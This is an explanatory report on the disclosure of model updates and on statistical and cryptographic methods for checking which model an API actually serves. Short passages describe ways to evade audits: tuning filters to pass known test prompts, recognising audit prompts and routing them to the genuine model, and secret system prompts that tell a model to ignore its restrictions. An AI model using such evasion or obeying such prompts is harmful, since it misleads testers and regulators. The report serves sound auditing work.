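In *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, Sophia Abraham of Pivotal Research and Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford examined how well providers document changes to the models they serve. They scored nine developers that run their own APIs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, including ones on version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, and links between safety tests and served models. They also scored seven hosts on a separate set of four questions.

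One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. Each score comes with a quoted passage, a source and an access date, and there are more than 270 evidence entries in total. Where no developer met a criterion, the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording the zeros. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score independently, so the study can't measure how often two raters would agree.

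OpenAI earned the most points, 23 of 37, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere was scored out of 35 because the two chatbot questions didn't apply to it, and its 22 points are a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's. The totals are less informative than the individual counts.

| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its API model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
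| Compares safety results between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents a model name that customers can rely on to stay fixed | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

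Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but most entries are about launches and prices. In the study's text, four developers also describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, but in its score code the number is three. Seven developers run a chatbot as well as an API, and none of those seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

Six developers repeat their safety evaluations after major releases. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports how refusal rates changed from the previous version, and xAI used its card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in earlier results. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that developers publish substantial evaluations but provide no public way to link them to the models they serve.

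Only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the API name "claude-opus-4-7" refers to a single snapshot. The study calls this a partial pass because some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is a cautious way to describe a risk, but an outsider who tests only the released model may be unable to reproduce that result.

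The zero in the last row depends on how strictly one reads the criterion, which is whether an outsider can use public information to trace an API response to the evaluation of the served snapshot. An outsider can arguably do this for Claude Opus 4.7 by following the name in the response to Anthropic's documentation and then to the system card. Abraham and Bucknall still gave Anthropic a zero because the outsider has to trust Anthropic at each step. They required a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers now in use match those evaluated. By that standard the zero is right, but it hides the difference between Anthropic's documentation and that of a developer whose safety report names only a model family.

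A developer that scored zero may still have tested the model it released. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight AI companies and recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai ran their final biological and chemical safety tests on the version they released. That comparison relies on the companies' own accounts, so it doesn't provide the outside check that the scorecard found missing.

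### GPT-5, step by step

Abraham and Bucknall imagine an auditor who wants to know whether GPT-5's published safety scores apply to the model in the API. They chose GPT-5 because OpenAI documented it unusually well, and they use it to show at what point the published results can't be linked to the model being served.

1. The auditor opens the forty-page system card and finds scores for each category of harm, under the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main".
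2. The auditor looks for those names in the API and finds dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI does not state in the card which snapshot produced the scores. The auditor could guess from the date, but nothing in the card would confirm the guess.
3. The auditor checks which content policy applied. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service, with no link to a model version. The auditor can't tell which revision was in force during the tests, or whether it still applies to the model in the API.
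4. The auditor considers repeating the tests, but OpenAI's terms restrict some kinds of benchmarking.

According to OpenAI, API customers could choose the reasoning model directly, but in ChatGPT OpenAI's router decided when to use it. The scores for "gpt-5-thinking" therefore covered only some of the answers that ChatGPT users received, and only OpenAI knew what share.

OpenAI kept the practice for later models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the tested model as "gpt-5.4-thinking", while the changelog lists the API model as "gpt-5.4".

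### One name, ten releases

The auditor had too many names to choose from for GPT-5, whereas the Chinese developer DeepSeek used one name for many models. It introduced the API name "deepseek-chat" in May 2024 and kept it while upgrading the model behind it. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months.

A ledger entry that gives only "deepseek-chat" could therefore refer to any of ten versions. If the entry also has the date of the run, a reader can look up the version in DeepSeek's release notes. DeepSeek published the changes, so they don't count as silent. But a ledger could wrongly list two scores for "deepseek-chat", taken a year apart, as conflicting results for one model.

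OpenAI released or updated its "chat-latest" alias five times between May and October 2026, and also changed the rule for what it points to. In June, OpenAI described it as the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and in August as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. Outside testers can use the alias to reach roughly what ChatGPT users get, but its name doesn't identify which snapshot they are reaching.

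Testers can reduce the problem by looking up a model's alias when they run the test and saving the result. Anthropic's *Mendapatkan Model*, the Indonesian edition of an API reference page, describes a request that returns the full model identifier behind an alias. The saved reply shows which snapshot Anthropic named on that day.

### A model name in a response is an assertion

The provider's server writes the model name into each response, and it might copy the name from the request or read it from a settings file.

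A provider can serve the wrong model by mistake. Suppose the hypothetical developer moves Model A to new machines, and a tenth of them load last year's model instead. The old model declines 90% of the test requests, while Model A declines 96%. Every response still carries the name "model-a-2026-10-20". If the requests are spread evenly across the machines, the overall refusal rate falls to 95.4%. That is well within the interval of 93.9% to 97.4% around the original result, so an outsider who repeated the test would probably not notice the mistake.

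More detail in the response wouldn't let a customer verify which model produced it. The provider could add a hash of the weights, but a customer who doesn't have the weights can't check it. A signature on each response would make it harder for the provider to deny later what it claimed, but the claim could still be false.

Proof that a provider serves the model that was evaluated has to depend on what the provider ran. Special hardware of the kind tested in *Attestable Audits* can supply this evidence if the provider installs it and outsiders trust its maker. Testers can also detect some model substitutions without the provider's help by statistically comparing the model's answers with earlier ones.

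### Replicate's hashes and Anthropic's fixed names

Replicate, one of the seven hosts in *Silent Updates*, already provides part of this link. It identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so it can't quietly reuse a version's name for different files. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other provider, and they take Replicate's system as evidence that such fixed links are technically feasible.

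They also write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one, but this overstates what someone who uses only the API can check. A person with the files can recompute the hash, while a customer who receives only answers has to trust that Replicate ran the files it named. The hash also can't cover software outside the hashed package, such as a separate filter or router. It helps with a published safety result only if the developer or tester included the hash in the report.

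Anthropic relies on a written promise. Its earlier documentation, *The next generation of Claude Models*, stated that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform and did not change. Anthropic now makes a similar promise about its undated model names, but that promise doesn't cover the router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. Anthropic tells customers that an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause of unexpected differences in behaviour.

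The promise makes records easier to read because each model name should refer to one set of weights. Outsiders can hold Anthropic to the promise, but it doesn't give them a way to detect a breach.

### Changes in practice during 2026

The study relies on documents that Abraham and Bucknall consulted around May 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since made relevant changes.

On November 3, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) listed Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as existing models whose text now carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks it as AI-generated. The models kept their old names. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the law gives companies a transition period to add marking to models launched before August 2, 2026.

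Claude Opus 4.7 earned Anthropic its partial pass in the study. Its system card predates the watermark, so even for the best-documented link in the sample, the model now served generates text somewhat differently from the one tested. The effect on refusals may well be negligible, and Anthropic disclosed the change with a date. For Sonnet 4.6, the effect also depends on the tester's settings, because text from requests with a non-default temperature might not carry the watermark. Two runs on the same day under the same model name could therefore differ in whether their text is watermarked.

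OpenAI has changed how it names snapshots. Its reference page *GPT-5.5* lists a dated snapshot, "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", while *GPT-6 Astra* lists only "gpt-6-astra", which OpenAI calls the default snapshot. OpenAI says on both pages that snapshots let customers lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent.

With only one name in the API, an auditor no longer has to guess which dated snapshot a system card refers to, but also loses the date that would have made a replacement easy to spot. Anthropic explains on one page that its undated names are fixed, while OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra has only the general sentence about snapshots. The September image fix changed the behaviour of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so customers can't assume that an undated OpenAI name guarantees identical behaviour.

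Neither company's model pages or release notes describe a way for customers to verify that the served model is the one described in the system card. The changes so far affect how models are named and what the companies disclose, but they do not alter the study's central finding.

### Three triggers for disclosure or re-testing

Most rules on AI leave unclear which changes a provider has to report, using terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification", often without a measurable threshold. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training and wouldn't cover a new classifier or system prompt.

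Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty under the EU's AI Act or the code of practice that accompanies it.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers across a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the model's documentation |
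| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, classifiers, routing or tools | Log and disclose the change within a set time |

The first two need thresholds, which the researchers leave for others to calibrate. Chance variation makes these hard to set. Suppose a regulator required a new evaluation whenever the refusal rate on the invented 500 requests moved by more than two percentage points. If each answer varied independently and the true rate stayed at 96%, two runs of an unchanged model would differ by that much roughly one time in ten. A larger test or repeated runs would reduce these false alarms. A wider threshold would too, but it would miss more real changes.

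The component trigger avoids this problem because the change itself creates the duty to disclose. It would cover the classifiers and routers that Anthropic's promise leaves out. But its list of components includes tokenizers (the software that splits text into word fragments) and computing budgets while omitting numerical precision, which the study treats as part of the model. A provider that rounded its weights more coarsely would have to disclose this only if the effect met one of the other two triggers. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster after changes to its serving software, with the weights unchanged. It's unclear whether an update like that would count as a component change under the proposal.

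Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could optimise for the reference tests. The hypothetical developer could adjust a new filter until Model A again declined 480 of the 500 known requests, even as it became more willing to answer similar requests in Portuguese. If the regulator's prompts were all in English, neither the capability trigger nor the drift trigger would go off. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, and accept that this would reduce the problem but not remove it.

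A provider can evade the component trigger by not reporting a change, but not by doing well on a test. Outsiders can't see most system prompts, classifiers or routers, so a regulator would need access to the provider's internal change logs to enforce the rule. The researchers expect providers to resist because the rule would add costs, expose them to audits and reduce their flexibility. They note that formal rules already govern how changes to aircraft, medicines and medical devices are disclosed and re-tested, though they don't claim that AI carries the same risks.

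## Testing which model answers behind an API

A repeated safety test can miss that a provider has substituted another model, because the refusal rate may barely change. The text of the answers contains more evidence, since two models that refuse equally often still tend to choose different words. A tester can compare the wording statistically without the provider's help.

### False alarms and power

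The tester compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a reference, a source that the tester trusts to be the right model. A model's answers vary, so the sets will differ even if one model wrote both. The tester therefore checks whether they differ more than two sets from the same model normally would.

A false alarm occurs when the test flags an API that serves the right model. Testers choose the false alarm rate, commonly 5%. Power is the probability that the test flags an API that serves a different model. It rises with the number of answers and with the difference between the models. A test with 30% power misses seven substitutions in ten, so passing it is weak evidence that the API serves the right model.

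Even a powerful test can produce mostly false alarms if substitution is rare. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 APIs, 50 of which serve the wrong model, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. The test flags 40 of the 50 that serve the wrong model, but also about 48 of the 950 that serve the right one. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough to justify an accusation on its own.

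### Comparing answers with a copy of the model

A reference is easiest to get for an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power can run the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared hosts' answers with answers from such copies. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of answers:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)]

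Here a and a′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, b and b′ are two API answers to it, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average. The researchers measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or character.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two API answers. If a reference answer and an API answer also match at 12 on average, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12, or 0. If they match at 9, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, or 6. To see whether 6 is unusual, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two new groups many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the test flags the API.

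In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, each a single model at a single provider, that served four of Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The researchers accepted as correct both full-precision weights and the 16-bit weights that hosts commonly use to save resources. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers disclosed his role and shared no results with any of the companies before publication.

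The MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider that sees the same prompt ten times may suspect an audit. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the API only once. The tester's own copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times and scores every answer, including the API's, by where the chosen tokens stood in the copy's ranking of likely next tokens. The tester then finds the place of the API answer's score among the 100 reference scores. If the API runs the right model, these places should be spread evenly across the 100 prompts, so a cluster at one end suggests a different model.

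This test can also detect hidden instructions, which matters for safety results. Zhu and colleagues added secret system prompts that told a model to ignore its restrictions. They varied the share of requests affected from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 86% and 90% for three such prompts on two models. It was only about 5% for 8-bit versions of two models, so a host could compress those models with little risk of detection.

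A flagged difference may also have a trivial cause. When the researchers tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged it every time, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

### When a substitute answers only some requests

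A host can save money quietly by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, which makes the MMD test much weaker. If a fraction r of the answers comes from the substitute, the true MMD is r² times what it would be under full substitution, so at 10% substitution it is one hundredth as large.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from 8-bit versions of the same models. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the MMD test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an API that served only the original model.

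Honest hosts run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. A test that compares every host with one standard set-up may therefore wrongly flag an honest host as serving a different model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address both problems by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The tester needs the model's weights but only the returned text from the API. The test has three steps:

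1. The tester's copy reads each answer and calculates how surprising every token was. A token's surprisal, s, is the negative logarithm of the probability the copy gave it. H is the average surprisal the copy expected at that point, and σ² is the expected variance. The answer's score is z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √Σσ², summed over its tokens.
2. The tester finds the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. Most legitimate settings shift all the answers together, so this removes much of their effect.
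3. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold, the tester runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups, finds the count that honest answers rarely exceed in each, and takes the highest.

For 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8. The researchers tried the method on 26 endpoints that served Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They had relied on documentation and a short probe to decide that these endpoints served the stated model, so they could not rule out that some used a substitute.

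To measure the test's statistical power, Mei and colleagues mixed answers from real substitute APIs with answers from their own copy of the claimed model. The table gives the share of simulated audits that detected the substitute. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and were generated with default settings.

| Claimed model → substitute | Answers | 5% substituted, 200 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 25%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests |
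|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B → Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B → Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B → Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B → DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B → Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

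The test easily detected a model from another family but often missed the previous version of the same model. The second and third rows involve the same substitute model, so the large gap between them must come from how each service ran it. Doubling the number of requests helped in most cases but not in the third row.

With the same allowance for legitimate set-ups, the MMD and rank tests never detected the main substitutes at a 10% substitution rate with 200 short-answer requests. Mei and colleagues had adapted both older tests, which were not designed for such a broad definition of honesty. They also tried the MMD test closer to its original design, with ten answers per prompt, on two substitutes for Qwen. It still detected neither at substitution rates up to 25%.

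The test can't reliably detect very rare substitution. If a substitute model answered 1% of 200 requests, it would write about two answers. Even if both looked odd, the total number of odd answers would usually stay below the threshold.

A safety tester also needs to decide which differences matter. One host adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones, although nothing suggested a substitute model. Hosts that served 4-bit weights passed the test when answers were short. Either change could alter a refusal rate, so a test of the model's identity doesn't establish whether an old safety score still applies.

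All these tests are vulnerable to a provider that recognises audit prompts and sends them to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion. Public safety tests such as HarmBench would be easy to recognise, so a tester should also send unpublished prompts that look like everyday traffic.

### Closed models and stored answers

The rank test and API-TAIL require the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. A tester can check a reseller of a closed model by using the developer's own API as the reference.

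Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Their fingerprinting tool asks a set of questions and matches the answers to the nearest model on a list. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one but differed substantially from the official API. In a trial where the researchers knew the true models, the tool had a false alarm rate of 3% and missed 5% of substitutions. The MMD test had a false alarm rate of 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

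A fingerprint match to another model doesn't prove which model is running. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API on a hard mathematics test. A model that small would probably have done much worse, so the fingerprint test may have identified the wrong substitute. A model can also match its advertised name and still perform far worse than it does through the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, against 84% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning budget.

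Two newer methods use little data. In *Forty Questions* (2026), forty one-word answers to questions such as "Name a color" identified the correct model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. The tester can add a new model to the list by sampling it once, without access to its weights. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes a way to audit conversations by comparing replies with fresh reference replies to the same history. The audit detected 81% of sessions with a substitute model, and auditing four turns cost about $0.45 for Anthropic's Sonnet.

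Partial substitution is again harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of requests goes to another model by comparing answers with profiles of known models. The researchers tested the method on 10,200 answers from 17 endpoints, using mixtures they made themselves. It could miss substitution when the claimed model had no distinctive style, as with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

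A tester who doubts the developer's own API has no independent reference, so they can only compare its current answers with older ones stored in a ledger. Gao and colleagues suggested using earlier answers from the same API as a baseline, and later methods have made such monitoring much cheaper.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. The tester averages these over repeated requests in two periods and calculates

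S = the average over all tokens of |mean log probability in period 1 − mean log probability in period 2|

Shuffling the requests between the periods shows how large S would be by chance. This is necessary because log probabilities vary between identical requests to an unchanged model. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in detail in *Beyond Reproducibility*.

The method can detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors followed 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and two didn't answer.

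Frequent checks need a strict threshold, because a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. In this study, a change counted only if S exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and was also large in absolute terms.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic as not providing them in March 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method that needs only the returned tokens. It searches for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, the API sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to the model can break the tie so that only one appears.

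If two tokens are equally likely, three requests will all return the same one a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. The researchers therefore combine five prompts, sampling each 50 times for the baseline and three times for each later check. Over 23 days, they monitored 53 endpoints and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for an old Mistral model to a different model.

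The tests that can use a stored baseline need different material in the ledger:

| Test | What the ledger must store | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | Several answers to each prompt | Cost of repeated answers |
| One-word questions | Repeated one-word answers | Similar models may answer alike |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities of one token, from repeated requests | Many APIs don't return them |
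| Tied tokens | About 50 first tokens for each of five special prompts | Needs a low temperature and a visible first token |

The last obstacle matters for the newest closed models. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and the researchers couldn't monitor two models because the API hid their reasoning. They ran their trials on cheap endpoints, so the results may not apply to the most expensive models.

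An ordinary safety run makes a poor baseline because the MMD formula compares pairs of stored answers to the same prompt, and such a run often has only one answer per item. When an outsider tests Model A, it would help to send 25 extra prompts ten times each and store the 250 answers with the exact settings. The outsider could repeat this a day later to see how much the answers vary before any known change.

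Some of the prompts should be close to the limit of what the safety filter allows. Even a very sensitive test that sends only the letter "x" would miss a new filter that blocks hacking requests, because the filter wouldn't change the model's reply to that prompt.

A detected difference shows that something has changed since the baseline but doesn't identify the cause. The provider may have replaced the weights, edited the system prompt or installed new chips. One of the 37 suspected changes probably came from the software that turns tokens into text, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The tester has to run the safety evaluation again to find out whether the change affected safety.

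If the test finds no difference, the model may still have changed in ways that the prompts don't reveal. The baseline could also have come from the wrong model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of services that resell API access, makes this point about the tied-token method, which detects changes but doesn't identify the original model. If the hypothetical developer evaluated Model A internally but served a cheaper model through the API from the first day, the stored answers would match today's.

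### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can provide evidence about a closed model without revealing its weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that protects the program and data inside from the machine's operator. The hardware hashes what the provider loaded and signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones.

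*Attestable Audits* proposes running safety tests inside such hardware. If the hypothetical developer did this and ran its public service there too, and the hashes of the weights matched, customers could confirm that the 96% came from the weights now in use. Outside testers would not need to see the weights or collect thousands of answers.

Cai and colleagues measured how much attestation slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. For a single request, the wait for the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds, and output fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how providers work, total output fell by less than 3%. They did not test a model spread over many chips, where the slowdown could be different.

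For attestation to work, the provider must use chips that support it and offer it to customers, who must trust the chips' manufacturer. Someone must also inspect the serving software, because customers can't tell much about what code does from its hash alone. In 2025, Cai and colleagues considered adoption by providers the main barrier.

Attestation, like Replicate's hashes, doesn't cover a router or safety filter that runs elsewhere. The customer's connection must also lead to the attested machine, or the provider could show evidence from one server and send answers from another.

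### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip's manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the answer was computed with those weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, anyone can check it without learning the weights, so the method could in principle work for closed models.

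The main obstacle has been the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed several minutes for a 13-billion-parameter language model and produced proofs of about 200 kilobytes, according to Chauvin and colleagues' study of log probabilities. That is far too slow to do for every chatbot answer, but a provider might manage it for a small random sample.

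Methods that need less computation give up some of these guarantees. TOPLOC (2025) uses a hash that tolerates small numerical differences, which greatly reduces the overhead but still requires the provider's help. *DiFR* (2025) compares the provider's tokens with those of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. An honest provider's tokens should nearly always match, so each answer gives much stronger evidence than in a test that compares only overall patterns. For a closed model, though, only someone with access to the weights could run the trusted copy.

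Like attestation, a proof about the weights can leave out the filter and system prompt. The hypothetical developer would also need to record the commitment to Model A's weights in the ledger when it ran the safety test. Otherwise, a customer could verify that today's answers came from some fixed set of weights, but not that those weights produced the 96% result.

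## Re-running an evaluation: chance variation and real disagreement

Suppose an outsider repeats the invented test through the developer's API with the same requests, settings and judge model. Model A gives 465 safe answers where the developer recorded 480, a rate of 93% instead of 96%. Before accusing anyone of an error or looking for a substituted model, the outsider needs to know how much two runs of an unchanged model can differ.

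### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If a token that begins a refusal has a 96% chance and one that begins a helpful answer has a 4% chance, about one reply in 25 will start helpfully. The model then continues from what it has written, so a single token can decide the whole answer. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. A fixed seed should make the random choices repeat from run to run.

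Neither control removes the effect of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

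A model's calculations contain an enormous number of such sums, and the order in which the chip adds the numbers can depend on which other requests the provider processes in the same batch. Other users' requests can therefore slightly shift the model's token probabilities. If two tokens are almost tied, this shift can change which one the model picks, even at temperature zero.

Fu and colleagues measured these shifts in four open models, running each on a single Nvidia or Huawei chip and varying the other prompts processed alongside. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. The shifts were of similar size in all four models. Requests that a model is almost certain to refuse should therefore give steady results in a safety test, and most changes should come from borderline requests. Long answers also have more chances to diverge. Calculating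 with 32 bits per number instead of 16 reduces the problem, but storing the weights that way doubles the memory they need.

### Repeated requests to current APIs

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, measured how often current commercial models change their verdicts. In October 2026, Suzuki tested seven models through two services each, giving 14 combinations of model and service. Each of 70 prompts contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and a requirement from US guidance. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", and quote its evidence. Each combination received every prompt, unchanged, five times a day on two consecutive days.

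None of the 14 returned the same output every time for every prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict. The task resembles a judge model's work, since both involve reading a text and applying a written criterion, but the task is not a refusal test. The table shows the first day's results from the developers' own APIs and the controls those APIs accepted.

| Model | Temperature | Seed | Prompts with a changed verdict (of 70) |
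|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Rejected | Accepted | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Rejected | Accepted | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected | Not accepted | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | Not accepted | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted | Not accepted | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Accepted but ignored | Accepted | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accepted but ignored | Accepted | 0 |

The old advice to set the temperature to zero and fix the seed is no longer much use with these seven models. Testers could not do both on any of them. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero, and its verdicts still changed on four prompts. A tester should record when an API does not apply a setting, because a run record listing "temperature 0" for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be misleading.

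Most of the changes were between a definite verdict and no verdict. On 42 of the 48 prompts with changes in the table, at least one of the five answers was "Cannot determine". Eight of the 14 combinations allowed the models' reasoning to be reduced, and in seven of those, more prompts had changed verdicts with reduced reasoning. For GPT-6 Luna at OpenAI, the number rose from 14 to 42.

The zeros for Gemini don't prove that its verdicts are stable. A model with a 45% chance of departing from its usual verdict in each run would still give that verdict five times in a row about 5% of the time.

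Someone who runs an open model can get exact repeats with batch-invariant serving, which makes each request's calculations independent of the other requests in the batch. Suzuki tried this with Google's Gemma 4 31B, sending the 70 prompts from eight senders at once. With the feature on, all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier run that sent the prompts one at a time. With it off, the text varied on 58 prompts and the verdict on five. The feature lengthened the run by 18%, from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes.

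One of the other models Suzuki tried, Qwen3.8-27B, could not run in this mode. In a larger test, moving Gemma to a different type of Nvidia chip changed 30 of 650 verdicts on identical prompts, so the record has to include the hardware. Suzuki works for a company that sells a system built on this kind of serving, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced its results.

Customers of the commercial services in the study had no equivalent switch. An outsider who re-runs a test on a closed model should therefore expect some verdicts to change, and has to judge whether chance can explain the number of changes and their direction.

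### Comparing 480 with 465

If the outsider has only the two totals, the usual approach is to treat the runs as separate samples. Together they contain 945 safe answers out of 1,000, or 94.5%. The test divides the gap between the two rates by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (0.96 − 0.93) ÷ √(0.945 × 0.055 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 2.1

The p-value is about 0.04, which means a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the true rate were the same in both runs.

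With both instance files, the outsider can compare the verdicts request by request:

| | Re-run: safe | Re-run: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: safe | 455 | 25 | 480 |
| First run: unsafe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 465 | 35 | 500 |

McNemar's test uses only the items whose verdict changed. If the model is the same, an item is as likely to turn from safe to unsafe as the other way round, so the 35 changed items should split about evenly. They split 25 to 10. Without a continuity correction, a small adjustment that some versions of the test include, the result is

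χ² = (25 − 10)² ÷ (25 + 10) = 6.4

and p is about 0.01. An exact version, which treats each changed item as a coin toss, gives 0.017 and is the safer choice when few items have changed.

The paired test is more sensitive because it accounts for both testers using the same 500 requests. The first formula allows for the possibility that one tester drew harder requests than the other, which couldn't happen here. Under that formula, chance would typically move the gap by about 7.2 answers, compared with 5.9 under the paired test. The paired figure is lower because some requests tend to get the same verdict both times. Ten requests got an unsafe answer in both runs. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, these totals would produce only one or two such requests.

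The same totals can also result from very different changes in individual items. If 15 items had turned unsafe and none had turned safe, χ² would be 15 and p about 0.0001. If 35 had turned unsafe and 20 safe, χ² would be 4.1 and p about 0.04. An outsider with only the totals would get a z of 2.1 in both cases.

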